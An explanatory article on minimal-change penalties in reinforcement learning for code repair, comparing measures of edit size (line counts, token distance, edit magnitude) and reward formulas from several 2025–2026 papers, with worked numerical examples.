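# Diff-size and edit-distance penalties in reinforcement learning for code

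## What is a minimal-change penalty, and what problem does it address?

A minimal-change penalty is a term in a reinforcement-learning reward that lowers the score of a code edit as the edit grows. Developers of code models add it because the usual reward depends only on whether the edited program passes its tests, which doesn't limit how much of the program the model rewrites. The penalty can count the changed lines or measure the edit distance between the old and new code, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. A related approach restricts which files a patch may change. Most of the experiments date from 2026 and concern bugs inside a single function.

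### One bug and two passing repairs

*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) gives a simple example of the problem. A function from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks with reference solutions and tests, has an off-by-one error in a boundary. Changing one line fixes it, and the function then passes all five of its tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 instead deleted five lines from the broken function and inserted 60, which validate the inputs, convert data types, mask missing values and resample a curve. This version also passes the five tests, but they require none of the additional code.

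The bug did not require a rewrite of that size. Zhu and colleagues gave the same input to 20 frontier models and collected five answers from each. Among the models whose five answers all passed, the median patch ranged from 2 to 60 inserted lines, and the newest releases did not always insert fewer lines than the models they replaced.

Over-editing means changing more code than the task requires, even when the result passes its tests. This definition can only be applied when someone knows what the task requires. To ensure this, Zhu and colleagues took 400 correct functions and injected one or two small errors into each, so that undoing the errors gives a known correct change, called the reference patch. They excluded refactoring and new features because a developer who asks for either may want a broad rewrite.

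### How training on tests works

Reinforcement learning for code repeats the same steps on many tasks. The model receives a task, such as a broken function and a description of what the function should do, and samples several answers, each a complete attempt at the repair. A program tests every answer and assigns it a numerical reward, which in the simplest case is 1 if all tests pass and 0 otherwise. An update then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with high rewards more likely and answers with low rewards less likely.

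Tests are the standard source of reward for this kind of work. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and recommends test execution as the primary reward for program repair and for resolving issues in whole repositories, wherever tests exist. Its taxonomy has five kinds of signal: execution, similarity to a reference, retrieval quality, test coverage and learned preference. It does not include the size of the change to the original program, although a similarity score against a reference patch may capture some of this indirectly.

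Most of the experiments on edit size use GRPO, group relative policy optimization, or a close variant. GRPO samples a group of answers to one task and judges each answer against the others in its group. The result of that comparison is the advantage:

advantage = (reward of the answer − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that a model produces four answers to the off-by-one bug.

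| Answer | Lines changed | Tests | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: corrects the boundary | 1 | pass | 1 | +1 |
| B: rewrites the function | 65 | pass | 1 | +1 |
| C: alters the wrong line | 1 | fail | 0 | −1 |
| D: returns the code unchanged | 0 | fail | 0 | −1 |

The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two passing answers get an advantage of +1 and the two failing answers get −1. The update therefore favors A and B alike. GRPO also assigns an answer's advantage to every token (a word or fragment of a word) in it, so the 60 unnecessary lines in B get the same +1 as the one correction that fixed the bug.

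The problem remains with a stronger model. If all four answers pass, every reward equals the group's average and every advantage is zero. The group may contain a one-line fix and three long rewrites, but training on the test reward does not push the model toward the short one. Groups in which every answer passes become more common as pass rates rise.

### What happens to edit size

A reward that ignores edit size could in principle leave it unchanged. Two groups of researchers trained models with test results as the only reward and tracked the size of their edits.

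In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied function-level repairs in Python and in Verilog, a hardware description language. They built the training data by having a model inject bugs into correct programs, producing 10,242 broken Python programs and 11,200 broken Verilog programs, and they sampled eight answers per task. They measured the size of a repair by its edit cost, the number of line edits divided by the number of lines in the broken program. During training, the share of correct repairs and the edit cost both rose, with the edit cost eventually passing 0.6, or more than six line edits for every ten lines in the broken program.

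The effect also appears in Ke and colleagues' results on separate test sets of 164 Python bugs and 352 Verilog bugs. They report pass@1, the ordinary pass rate, and the share of answers that both pass and change no more than the reference patch does. Dividing the second number by the first gives the share of passing repairs that were minimal.

| Qwen2.5-Coder model | Pass@1, before → after | Passing and minimal, before → after | Minimal share of passing repairs, before → after |
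|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Python | 53.8% → 80.5% | 33.7% → 34.3% | 63% → 43% |
| 7B, Python | 86.3% → 89.8% | 60.7% → 47.4% | 70% → 53% |
| 3B, Verilog | 45.9% → 47.9% | 34.1% → 18.6% | 74% → 39% |
| 7B, Verilog | 57.4% → 68.4% | 36.7% → 8.5% | 64% → 12% |

The larger model's Verilog result is the starkest. Training on tests raised its pass rate by 11 points, but only about one in eight of its passing repairs was as small as the reference patch, down from nearly two in three before training. The smaller model's Python result is milder. Its pass rate rose by almost 27 points while the share of minimal correct repairs did not change, so nearly all of the net gain came from repairs that were larger than necessary.

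In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) ran a similar audit on a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. They used GRPO to train it to debug programs containing synthetic single-line bugs, with the test result as the only reward. The mean edit on the training set grew from 3.94 lines to 8.28. Edit size and pass rate both rose over the first 50 steps, fell over the next 50 and rose again over the following 50. Once the pass rate began to level off, edits kept growing in periodic bursts.

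The same audit included 200 bug-free programs, which the model should have returned unchanged. The share of outputs that did so, called the no-op rate, fell from 30.8% at the start of training to an average of 20.5% over the last three evaluations. Every training task contained a bug, so leaving the code unchanged could never earn a reward, and the model apparently learned to make edits even when the code needed no repair.

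Zhan and colleagues found that the growth in edits did not consistently extend to held-out tasks. On 1,205 such tasks, test-only training reduced the mean edit from 15.3 lines to 13.8 for the 4B model and from 13.7 to 11.9 for a 9B model, but increased it from 7.4 to 7.9 for a 27B model. The untrained 4B model starts at 15.3 lines in this series and 3.94 in the other, so their line counts should not be compared directly. Edit precision, the share of changed lines that the repair needed, fell at all three sizes, from 35.8% to 30.0% at 4B, from 43.9% to 41.7% at 9B and from 49.8% to 43.2% at 27B. The no-op rate on a larger set of 1,512 correct programs also fell at every size. These results suggest that training on tests alone does not teach a model to confine its edits and often makes them less precise, while growth in the number of changed lines depends on the model and the tasks.

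The cause is less certain than the trend. Ke and colleagues suggest that the model makes large modifications to "hit" a correct solution without having located the error. That would explain the growth if large rewrites passed more often than small ones. But in the base models that Zhan and colleagues measured, smaller edits were slightly more likely to pass (the correlation was 0.13 at 4B and 0.14 at 9B). Zhan and colleagues still call the test-only reward the root cause of over-editing, but their data don't establish this. Their 4B model already changed 15.3 lines on average to repair single-line bugs before their training began.

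### Why the size of a change matters to users

A reviewer has to read every changed line of a patch, so review effort grows with the size of the edit, even when the bug is small. Zhu and colleagues tested whether their measure of edit size matches developers' judgments of how easy a patch is to review. Three developers with five to ten years of experience compared 100 pairs of patches without knowing which model had written each one. Both patches in a pair repaired the same program and passed its tests. When the majority had a preference, it found the patch with the smaller edit distance easier to review in 94.8% of cases. The study is small and did not measure review time, only developers' judgments, but the agreement is high.

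A large rewrite can also alter behavior that no test covers. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a program logged each processor measurement as a separate record on its own line. GPT-5.5 fixed the injected bugs but also made the program collect the measurements and write them as a single array. The tests passed, but any other program that read the log line by line would presumably have stopped working. The researchers had GPT-5.5 label 530 passing repairs with especially large excess edits, and it labeled 34.7% of them as changing outputs, side effects or how the program modifies data. This figure is rough, because five models that independently labeled a sample agreed only moderately on this category.

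Existing code often handles cases that a rewrite misses. Ke and colleagues give the example of a function that takes a number as text and rounds it to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero. The broken version had two rounding operations swapped, on two lines, but it handled trailing zeros and empty input. The model trained on tests alone discarded all of this and wrote a shorter function that rounds −14.5 to −14 instead of −15 and does not handle empty text. A model trained with an edit penalty replaced the two faulty lines and kept the rest.

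### Three families of remedy

The most direct remedy is to count the changed lines and reduce the reward accordingly. Ke and colleagues do this with EA-GRPO (edit-aware GRPO), which penalizes the larger correct edits in a group once enough of the group's answers pass. They chose to count lines because review tools display changes by line.

Edit distance over tokens is a finer measure than a line count, since it distinguishes a line with one changed operator from a line the model has replaced entirely. Zhu and colleagues subtract a penalty based on excess edit distance, which is the normalized size of the model's change minus that of the reference patch, so the penalty applies only to change beyond the known fix. They trained a 4B Qwen3 model with and without the penalty and tested it on kinds of bug absent from the training. The average excess in passing repairs was 0.189 when correctness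 was the only reward and 0.050 when the penalty was added. Line counts and edit distance overlap as measures, because a line count is itself an edit distance with whole lines as the units inserted, deleted or replaced.

Touched-file limits work at a coarser level, by capping the number of files in a patch, penalizing each additional file, or specifying which files the model may edit. They are relevant when a task spans a repository, but not for a bug inside one function. The closest established practice operates outside the reward. Zhan and colleagues describe some repair systems that first locate the fault and then constrain where the model can edit.

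The four answers from earlier show the effect of a size penalty. If the rewrite, B, loses 0.2 for its length and the one-line fix, A, loses nothing, the rewards become 1, 0.8, 0 and 0. A's advantage rises to about 1.2 and B's falls to about 0.8, so the update favors the short repair over the long one and still favors both over failure. Answer D, the untouched program, repairs nothing but has the smallest diff, so a penalty applied to every answer would penalize it least. Ke and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues therefore apply the size penalty only to answers that pass, and give every failed answer the same fixed score. Neither reward accounts for which changed lines made the repair, but the one used by Zhan and colleagues includes that check.

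## How is the size of a code change measured?

Researchers measure the size of a code change in different ways, and the choice of measure affects which answers a size penalty favors. For example, renaming a variable can change as many lines as rewriting the whole function, but it may change only a quarter as many tokens.

### One function and three patches

The function below should add up a list of numbers, but its loop stops one element early.

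```python
def add_up(xs):
    total = 0
    for i in range(len(xs) - 1):
        total += xs[i]
    return total
```

Suppose three models each submit a patch. The first, "the fix", deletes `- 1` from the loop and also serves as the reference patch. The second, "the rename", makes the same correction and changes the variable `total` to `s` in all three places. The third, "the rewrite", replaces the four lines of the body with `return sum(xs)`. All three patched functions return the right sum.

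### Lines

The most direct measure is the number of changed lines, but there are two ways to count them. A diff tool such as git lists a replaced line as one deletion and one insertion, which gives 2 line changes for the fix, 8 for the rename and 5 for the rewrite. Line edit distance counts a replacement once, which gives 1, 4 and 4. Ke and colleagues use the second count and divide it by the length of the original program:

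edit cost = line edit distance between the original and the edited program / number of lines in the original program

The example has five lines, so the fix has an edit cost of 0.2 and the other two patches each have an edit cost of 0.8. Calculating the edit cost requires only the original program and the model's version.

The rounding function in Ke and colleagues' case study is a more realistic example. It has 16 lines, not counting comments and blank lines. The correct repair replaces two of them, so its edit cost is 0.125. The model trained on tests alone produced a shorter, incorrect version that differs from the original by 14 line edits, so its edit cost is 0.875.

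Ke and colleagues consider it an advantage that a line count ignores how much of a line changed. Changing `a = b` to `a = c` replaces only one of three tokens but completely alters the assignment, so they argue that counting the whole line reflects the effect of the change better than counting a third of it.

### Tokens

Zhu and colleagues compute edit distance over tokens, which in this case are keywords, names, operators and punctuation marks. A long name therefore counts the same as a short one. They compare only the bodies of the two functions and divide by the length of the longer one:

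token distance = token edit distance between the original and the edited body / number of tokens in the longer body

The body of the example has 24 tokens. The fix deletes two tokens, the minus sign and the 1, for a distance of 2/24, or 0.083. The rename makes the same two deletions and replaces `total` three times, for a distance of 5/24, or 0.208. The rewrite takes 21 edits, for a distance of 0.875. The rename and the rewrite have the same line count, but the rewrite's token distance is about four times as large.

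Subtracting the size of the reference patch gives the excess edit distance:

excess edit distance = token distance of the model's patch − token distance of the reference patch

The excess is 0 for the fix, 0.125 for the rename and 0.792 for the rewrite.

Subtracting the size of the reference patch makes little difference on the paper's own benchmark of 400 Python functions, because the reference patches are small. Half of them require a single token edit, and their average normalized size is 0.017. Frontier models asked simply to fix the function had an average excess of 0.195, more than ten times as much. Distance and excess would differ more on tasks that require larger changes.

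The excess can also be negative, because reversing an injected bug gives a correct change but not always the smallest one. Zhu and colleagues trained one model directly on reference repairs and tested it on unfamiliar kinds of bug. In 21.3% of its correct repairs, it changed fewer tokens than the reference patch.

### Characters multiplied by lines

In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) study a different task. They take changes to single Rust functions from GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), have one model write its own version of the original function, and ask another model to apply the developer's change to that version. The changes include new behavior and refactoring as well as repairs. In one example, Olmo 3 7B, an open-weight model, made the requested change but also renamed the variable `tmp_dir` to `td`.

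Their measure multiplies two counts and then divides by the same product for the developer's edit:

edit magnitude = (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1)

relative magnitude = edit magnitude of the model's edit / edit magnitude of the developer's edit

The character count measures how much text changed, and the line count how many places the edit touched. In the example, the fix deletes four characters on one line, counting spaces, so its magnitude is (4 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 10. The rename changes 19 characters on four lines, for 20 × 5 = 100, and the rewrite changes 74 characters on four lines, for 75 × 5 = 375. If we treat the fix as the developer's edit, the relative magnitudes are 1, 10 and 37.5.

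Multiplying the two factors gives scattered edits a large magnitude. If a model repeats the same small edit on twice as many lines, both factors roughly double, so the magnitude grows about fourfold. A rename throughout a function therefore has a large magnitude, although the division offsets this if the developer made the same rename.

The developer's edit is a looser standard here than a reference patch is in a repair task, because the developer and the model start from different versions of the function. Their edits may differ in size even when both are as small as possible. Zhong and colleagues treat the size of the developer's edit as an estimate of how much change the task needs.

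The table compares the measures on the three patches. Its last row, added cognitive complexity, concerns branches and loops instead of size.

| Measure | Fix | Rename | Rewrite | Needs a reference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line edit distance | 1 | 4 | 4 | no |
| Edit cost | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | no |
| Token distance | 0.083 | 0.208 | 0.875 | no |
| Excess edit distance | 0 | 0.125 | 0.792 | yes |
| Edit magnitude | 10 | 100 | 375 | no |
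| Relative magnitude | 1 | 10 | 37.5 | yes |
| Added cognitive complexity | 0 | 0 | −1 | yes |

### Similarity to a reference patch is not a measure of size

Distance from the original code and excess over a reference patch both grow as the model changes more code. Some researchers instead reward similarity between the model's patch and the reference patch. This reward is easy to mistake for a size penalty because it also compares text and uses a known correct change.

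The best-known case is *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to resolve issues from real GitHub repositories. The model received the text of an issue and the full contents of the relevant files, and wrote a patch. The reward was −1 if the answer had the wrong format, and otherwise the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the model's patch and the one the developers had merged. Training did not run any tests, because tests on real repositories take a lot of computing and many repositories have no environment in which to run them.

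Wei and colleagues computed the similarity with SequenceMatcher, a tool in Python's standard library. It finds matching stretches of text and returns twice the number of matching characters divided by the total number of characters in both texts. Unnecessary lines lower this score, so the reward discourages some over-editing. But a patch also loses points if it is too short, or if it is the right size but in a different place.

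Two more patches to `add_up` show the difference. One leaves the loop alone and changes the last line to `return total + sum(xs[-1:])`, which adds the missing element. Like the reference patch, it is correct and changes one line, but the two share little text, so its similarity is low. The other changes `- 1` to `- 2`, which makes the bug worse. Its changed lines are almost identical to those of the reference patch, so its similarity is 0.97.

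Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may keep a model from exploring solutions that work equally well but look different. When they rewarded only exact matches, the average reward was still close to zero at the end of training because real patches vary too much to match exactly. The graded score produced better repairs. The model trained with it solved 41.0% of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of GitHub issues with tests, by sampling 500 patches per issue and submitting the highest-ranked one. This result shows that a similarity reward can teach repair, but not whether the patches were small.

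*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes the training of a general-purpose reasoning model, compares two versions of this reward for code repair. One measured the textual similarity of the patches, and the other used a language model to judge whether they were similar in meaning. The language model's judgments led to better repairs. Textual similarity scores below 0.5 tended to be unreliable as a reward, and a correct but unusual patch is likely to score in that range.

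Similarity scores that compare the edited code with the original are also awkward measures of size. Zhu and colleagues tested CodeBLEU, a common metric based on shared token sequences and similar structure. In two examples, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 both repaired the function. The o4-mini patches had the smaller token distance but renamed nearby variables, while GPT-4.1 rewrote entire statements. CodeBLEU scored the rewrites as the smaller changes because they left long stretches of code intact, while each renamed variable broke up the token sequences around it. In some cases, it also scored patches as smaller than the reference patch, which is hard to interpret.

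### What preprocessing hides

Researchers usually clean the code before measuring it, so that a model that changed only the layout doesn't appear to have rewritten the program. Ke and colleagues parse the programs and discard comments and redundant whitespace. Zhu and colleagues also remove comments and formatting differences. Zhong and colleagues run both versions through Rust's standard formatter, then delete comments and blank lines.

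In the correct repair of the rounding function, for example, the model fixed the two faulty lines and also removed a pair of redundant parentheses from a loop condition. A plain text comparison shows three changed lines, but a comparison of the parsed code shows only the two repaired lines because parsing discards the parentheses.

However, reviewers don't see the cleaned code. A model could delete every comment in a function and reformat all of its lines, and the change would still be zero by these measures. This weakens the argument for counting lines, which is that developers review a diff line by line. Cleaning doesn't remove names, so a rename counts in full even though it doesn't change the program's behavior.

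### What normalization distorts

Dividing the size of an edit by the length of the program makes edits to short and long programs comparable, but it can also equate changes that take very different amounts of work to review. Ke and colleagues note that changing 1 line out of 3 and changing 10 out of 30 give the same edit cost, although the second creates more work for whoever maintains the code. This matters when researchers average the edit cost over many programs. It does not affect comparisons between repairs of the same program, which are all divided by the same length, so it does not affect the comparisons in GRPO, which are only between answers to the same task.

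The denominator also determines how much added code raises the distance. Suppose a model keeps all 100 tokens of a function and adds new code. Dividing by the length of the longer version, as Zhu and colleagues do, gives a distance of 0.5 for 100 added tokens, 0.75 for 300 and 0.9 for 900. Dividing by the original length, as edit cost does, gives 1, 3 and 9. The first measure never exceeds 1, so once a rewrite is long, making it longer barely raises the distance. The second has no upper limit for additions, but deletions alone can never raise it above 1.

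Zhong and colleagues use a relative scale for most of their comparisons between models. On each task, the smallest edit by any of the models gets 0, the largest gets 1, and the rest fall in between, so a model's score depends on the other models in the comparison. Olmo 3 7B scored between 0.54 and 0.66 in a comparison of five models, depending on which model had written the original code. After the researchers added two variants of Olmo 3 7B, it scored between 0.45 and 0.54 on nearly the same tasks, though its own edits had not changed. The absolute figures are easier to interpret. On functions written by Qwen3.5, for instance, Olmo 3 7B changed 413 characters and 16.6 lines on average.

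### Combining size and correctness

A model can score well on size by changing almost nothing, so a size measure is only informative alongside a pass rate. Ke and colleagues combine the two in a metric called fix_p@k. A repair qualifies if it passes all tests and satisfies

edit cost of the repair / edit cost of the reference patch ≤ p

With p = 1, the repair can be no larger than the reference patch, and with p = 2, it can be up to twice as large. The rename and the rewrite of `add_up` are both four times the size of the fix, so neither would qualify even at p = 2.

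The k has the same role as in pass@k. If a model produces n answers and c of them qualify, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen answers qualifies is

fix_p@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Ke and colleagues sample 20 answers per task. If 8 of the 20 qualify, fix_p@1 is 8/20, or 0.40, and fix_p@5 is about 0.95.

On the Verilog bugs, GPT-4 had a pass@1 of 69.5%. Its fix_1@1, which counts only passing repairs no larger than the reference patch, was 2.3%. Allowing repairs up to twice the reference size raised the figure to 5.8%, so more than 90% of its passing repairs were over twice as large as the reference patch.

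Program length doesn't affect fix_p@k, because it divides both edit costs in the ratio and cancels out. Ke and colleagues nevertheless list as a limitation that changing 1 line in 3 counts the same as changing 10 lines in 30. Very small reference patches do cause a problem. If the reference changes one line, a repair can change one line or two but nothing in between, so p = 1.5 is no more lenient than p = 1. This probably explains why GPT-4's score on the Python bugs rises only from 52.2% to 53.3% between those two settings, then reaches 60.7% at p = 2.

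The choice between lines and tokens has a modest effect on rankings. Ke and colleagues recomputed fix_p@1 on Verilog with token distance for eight systems, counting trained and differently prompted versions of a model separately. The rankings stayed the same at p = 1 and p = 1.5, but at p = 2 the 7B model trained on tests alone moved from seventh place to fifth, with a score of 38.4% instead of 23.9%, although Ke and colleagues describe the rankings as fully consistent. On 1,123 correct Python repairs, Zhu and colleagues compared excess token distance with a line-based measure and one based on syntax trees, which represent the grammatical structure of the code. Each alternative had a rank correlation of about 0.91 with the token measure, and all three measures ranked four training methods in the same order. The unit matters more for individual patches, as the rename and the rewrite show.

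### Added cognitive complexity

A small patch can still make a function harder to follow, for example by nesting a new condition inside a loop. Zhu and colleagues therefore also use cognitive complexity, a score that G. Ann Campbell developed at the software company SonarSource. Roughly, each branch or loop adds one point, and most add another point for every level of nesting around them. A loop on its own scores 1, and an `if` inside it adds 2. A repair's added complexity is its score minus the reference version's.

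Given a plain repair request and no extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 added an average of 0.08 points per passing repair, and GPT-5.4 added 1.56. Their excess edit distances also differed, at 0.070 and 0.327 respectively.

The two measures can rank changes differently, however. In the example, the fix and the rename keep the loop, so they add no complexity. The rewrite removes the loop and scores −1, even though it is the largest change by token distance. Added complexity is a poor substitute for a size measure because a model can replace a whole function with simpler code and receive a better score than the reference patch.

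### Do the measures match developers' judgments?

The three developers who judged ease of review for Zhu and colleagues also chose the patch in each pair that was more faithful to the original code. Excess edit distance matched the majority's choice on faithfulness in 96.9% of the cases with a clear preference, and on ease of review in 94.8%. In the cases where added cognitive complexity differed between the patches, it matched the majority's choice only 69.2% of the time for faithfulness and 72.7% for ease of review. The developers, who were volunteers the researchers knew personally, gave unanimous answers on 89 of the 100 pairs for faithfulness and 77 for ease of review.

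These results support using token distance more than they support subtracting the reference patch's size. Both patches in a pair repaired the same program, so the researchers subtracted the same reference size from each, which did not change their order. The study also does not establish that an excess of 0.2 is equally burdensome in different functions.

A separate audit examined whether a large excess means that the model made unnecessary changes. One annotator inspected 100 correct repairs with high excess distances, found unnecessary edits in 79, judged 17 to be valid alternative fixes, and marked 4 as unclear. Excluding the unclear cases, 82.3% contained unnecessary edits (95% confidence interval 73.5% to 88.6%). A penalty on excess distance would also lower the reward for the valid alternative fixes.

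## How is the penalty combined with the reward for passing tests?

Reinforcement learning uses one number to score each answer, so a developer who wants small, correct patches has to decide how much size should count against correctness. Some researchers subtract a size penalty from the test reward, and others apply the penalty only when most answers pass. A developer can also multiply the test reward by a score for small edits, or normalize the two terms separately before adding them. Under some of these formulas, a small patch that fails its tests can earn more than a large patch that passes.

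### Four patches to score

Suppose a buggy program has 20 lines, each with 30 characters and 10 tokens. The developer's repair, which is the reference patch, changes one line. A model submits four patches. Three are correct and change 1, 4 and 12 lines. The fourth changes one line, builds, and passes every test that the buggy program passed, but it fails the tests for the bug.

Assume also that each patch replaces all the text on the lines it changes with the same amount of new text. Edit cost and token distance then both equal the share of lines changed, which is 0.05, 0.20 and 0.60 for the correct patches and 0.05 for the failing one. Subtracting the reference patch's 0.05 gives excess distances of 0, 0.15, 0.55 and 0. The scores below come from putting these numbers into the published formulas, not from training runs.

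### Subtracting the penalty

Zhu and colleagues use the simplest formula:

reward = 0.1 − 1.0 × excess edit distance, if the repair passes

reward = −0.2, if the repair fails or Python cannot parse it

The three correct patches earn 0.1, −0.05 and −0.45, and the failing patch earns −0.2. The correct 12-line patch therefore scores lower than the failing patch. Zhu and colleagues point out that this happens whenever the excess is above 0.3.

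Only the difference between the values 0.1 and −0.2 matters, because adding the same amount to every reward in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. That difference is 0.3 and the weight on excess distance is 1.0, so passing the tests raises the reward as much as reducing the excess distance by 0.3.

Some strong models over-edit by more than that. GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning has an average excess of 0.327, at which a passing repair would receive a reward of about −0.23, slightly less than a failure. The 4B model that Zhu and colleagues trained on correctness alone had an average excess of 0.189, at which the reward would be −0.089.

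The formula also lets the excess fall below zero. A passing repair that changes fewer tokens than the reference patch earns more than 0.1, so the model can increase its reward by shrinking an edit that is already as small as the reference.

Adding more penalties doesn't necessarily help. When Zhu and colleagues tried a reward that also penalized added cognitive complexity, the average excess was 0.151, compared with 0.050 without that penalty. They suggest that the complexity score is too coarse for small local repairs.

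### Subtracting the penalty inside a learned reward

The penalty can also enter one step earlier, through a model that predicts rewards. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BOOSTAPR*, do this for bugs in whole repositories. They first fine-tune a 32B model on working repairs, then have it write four patches for each bug and run the tests on every patch. Each patch receives a target score:

target = w_apply × (1 if the patch applies, otherwise 0) + w_test × (share of tests passed) − γ × min(η × size of the diff, r_max)

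They train a separate reward model to predict this target. In the last stage, they train the repair model with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a predecessor of GRPO that estimates advantages with a learned value function instead of comparing answers within a group. The reward is the reward model's prediction plus a penalty for badly formatted diffs. The size penalty therefore affects the repair model only as far as the reward model has learned it.

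The reward model learns partly from pairs of patches, where it is trained to give the higher score to the patch with the higher target. If two patches pass every test, the smaller one has the higher target, so the reward model learns to score it higher. The penalty is capped at r_max. Once η times the size of the diff reaches that cap, further lines don't lower the target, so two very large correct patches have the same target even if one is twice the size of the other.

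Unlike Zhu and colleagues' formula, this one also penalizes the size of failing patches and gives partial credit for tests passed. With partial credit, a failing patch can earn almost as much for tests as a complete repair. In a repository with 100 tests, a patch that fails only the test for the bug gets 0.99 × w_test, and a complete repair gets 1.00 × w_test. A modest size penalty could easily outweigh that difference and favor a short patch that leaves the bug in place.

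Whether this happens depends on the constants, but the paper's lists of hyperparameters don't include values for γ, η, r_max or the two weights. The final model resolves 40.7% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, but none of the ablations removes the size penalty, so its contribution to that result is unknown.

The reward model also receives only the patch, without the issue or the surrounding repository. It can measure the size of a diff directly, but it has to infer from the changed code whether the patch works, and it cannot determine how large a change the issue required. Li and colleagues nevertheless got better repairs this way than when they included the issue. They suspect that the extra context let the model learn to recognize easy issues instead of good patches. On held-out pairs, the reward model ranked the better patch higher 82.4% of the time.

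### Applying the penalty only when most answers pass

EA-GRPO, the method from Ke and colleagues, first calculates the share of correct answers in each group. If this share is below a threshold α, correct answers earn 1 and incorrect ones earn 0, as in ordinary training on tests. If the share is at least α, each correct answer loses part of its reward:

penalty = σ((edit cost of the answer − average edit cost of the correct answers) / standard deviation of the correct answers' edit costs)

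reward of a correct answer = 1 − β × penalty

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A correct answer of average size has a penalty of 0.5, and larger answers have a penalty closer to 1. An answer can lose at most β, the penalty coefficient. With β = 0.05, every correct answer keeps a reward of at least 0.95, so a failing answer can never outrank it.

For the 7B model on Python, the reported results use α = 0.8 and β = 0.05. Each group has eight answers, so at least seven must be correct before the size penalty applies. How often it applies therefore depends heavily on the model's pass rate. If each answer passes independently half the time, only 3.5% of groups reach the threshold. At a pass rate of 80%, about 50% of groups reach it, and at 90%, about 81% do.

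This sensitivity may explain why EA-GRPO's results on Verilog varied with model size. For the 7B model, the share of passing repairs that were no larger than the reference patch rose from 64% before training to 99% after. For the 3B model, which passes only about half of the Verilog tasks, the share went from 74% to 71%. Training on tests alone lowered it to 39%, so the penalty still helped, but the model probably reached the threshold on too few tasks to learn more from it. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that the best settings depend on how difficult the dataset is.

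The penalty compares an answer with the other correct answers in its group, so it needs no reference patch, but it also has no fixed standard for what counts as a large change. If all eight answers rewrite the whole function, the slightly shorter rewrites get the higher rewards, and the formula scores that group the same way as one in which every answer makes a small change.

In the example, three of the four patches pass. This pass rate of 0.75 is below the threshold of 0.8, so all three correct patches earn a reward of 1, including the one that changes 12 lines. If we lower the threshold to 0.5, the penalties are 0.27, 0.41 and 0.80, and with β = 0.05 the rewards are 0.987, 0.979 and 0.960.

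### Multiplying the two rewards

Zhong and colleagues multiply a score for small edits by a score for working code. They calculate the first from the edit's relative magnitude, which compares it with the developer's edit:

similarity reward = 1 / (1 + 0.33 × relative magnitude)

An edit the same size as the developer's scores 0.75, and one ten times that size scores 0.23. Zhong and colleagues adapted the formula, including the constant 0.33, from GR3, a method that discourages models from writing unnecessarily long answers. GR3 compares an answer's length with the average in its group, whereas they compare an edit's size with that of the developer's edit.

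The second score is the execution reward, which gives partial credit:

execution reward = 0.2 × (1 if the code builds, otherwise 0) + 0.4 × (share of old tests passed) + 0.4 × (share of new tests passed)

The old tests are those the function passed before the edit, and the new tests are those it failed. Because the two groups are separated, the new tests are always worth 0.4 however many old ones there are, which avoids the dilution that a large test suite causes in the formula from Li and colleagues.

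The final reward is the execution reward multiplied by the similarity reward. Code that doesn't build and receives no credit for tests earns nothing, however small the edit. A complete edit earns the full similarity reward. Most of the difficulty comes from patches that build and keep the old behavior but don't make the requested change. These have an execution reward of 0.6, so they can earn up to 60% of the maximum if they change very little. Returning the function unchanged is one such case.

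The developer's one-line edit in the example has a magnitude of (30 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 62. The correct four-line patch has a magnitude of (120 + 1) × (4 + 1) = 605, which is 9.8 times as large. Its reward is therefore 1 / (1 + 0.33 × 9.8), or about 0.24. The failing one-line patch has the same magnitude as the developer's edit, so its reward is 0.75 × 0.6, or about 0.45, almost twice that of the correct patch.

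The one-line developer edit makes this case especially strict, but a correct patch can score below a failing one without being an extreme rewrite. A correct patch earns less than the failing patch's 0.45 once its relative magnitude exceeds about 3.7. Here a correct two-line patch would earn 0.51 and a correct three-line patch 0.34. If the failing patch changes almost nothing, it earns close to 0.6, and a correct patch falls behind at a relative magnitude of about 2. Because magnitude is characters multiplied by lines, an edit reaches that point with roughly 1.4 times as many characters and lines as the developer's.

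Multiplication causes the reversal only when failing patches get partial credit. If the execution reward were 0 for every patch that fails a test, the failing patch would get 0 and no correct patch could fall below it. But a model that rarely completes an edit would then receive almost no reward to learn from. Olmo 3 7B, the model that Zhong and colleagues trained, completed fewer than a quarter of the edits before training, so partial credit had a clear purpose.

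### What each formula would reinforce

The table shows each patch's reward, with its advantage in parentheses. All advantages use the full GRPO formula, including division by the standard deviation. Zhu and colleagues describe subtracting only the average, which changes the size of their advantages but not the signs.

| Patch | Subtraction | Gate closed (α = 0.8) | Gate open (α = 0.5, β = 0.05) | Multiplication |
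|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1 line | 0.10 (+1.23) | 1 (+0.58) | 0.987 (+0.60) | 0.75 (+1.45) |
| Correct, 4 lines | −0.05 (+0.49) | 1 (+0.58) | 0.979 (+0.59) | 0.24 (−0.50) |
| Correct, 12 lines | −0.45 (−1.48) | 1 (+0.58) | 0.960 (+0.54) | 0.04 (−1.25) |
| Failing, 1 line | −0.20 (−0.25) | 0 (−1.73) | 0 (−1.73) | 0.45 (+0.31) |

With multiplication, the failing patch has a positive advantage, so the update would make it more likely and the correct four-line patch less likely. Subtraction makes both the failing patch and the correct 12-line patch less likely, but it discourages the correct one more. Gating always favors the correct patches, and at these settings it hardly distinguishes between them.

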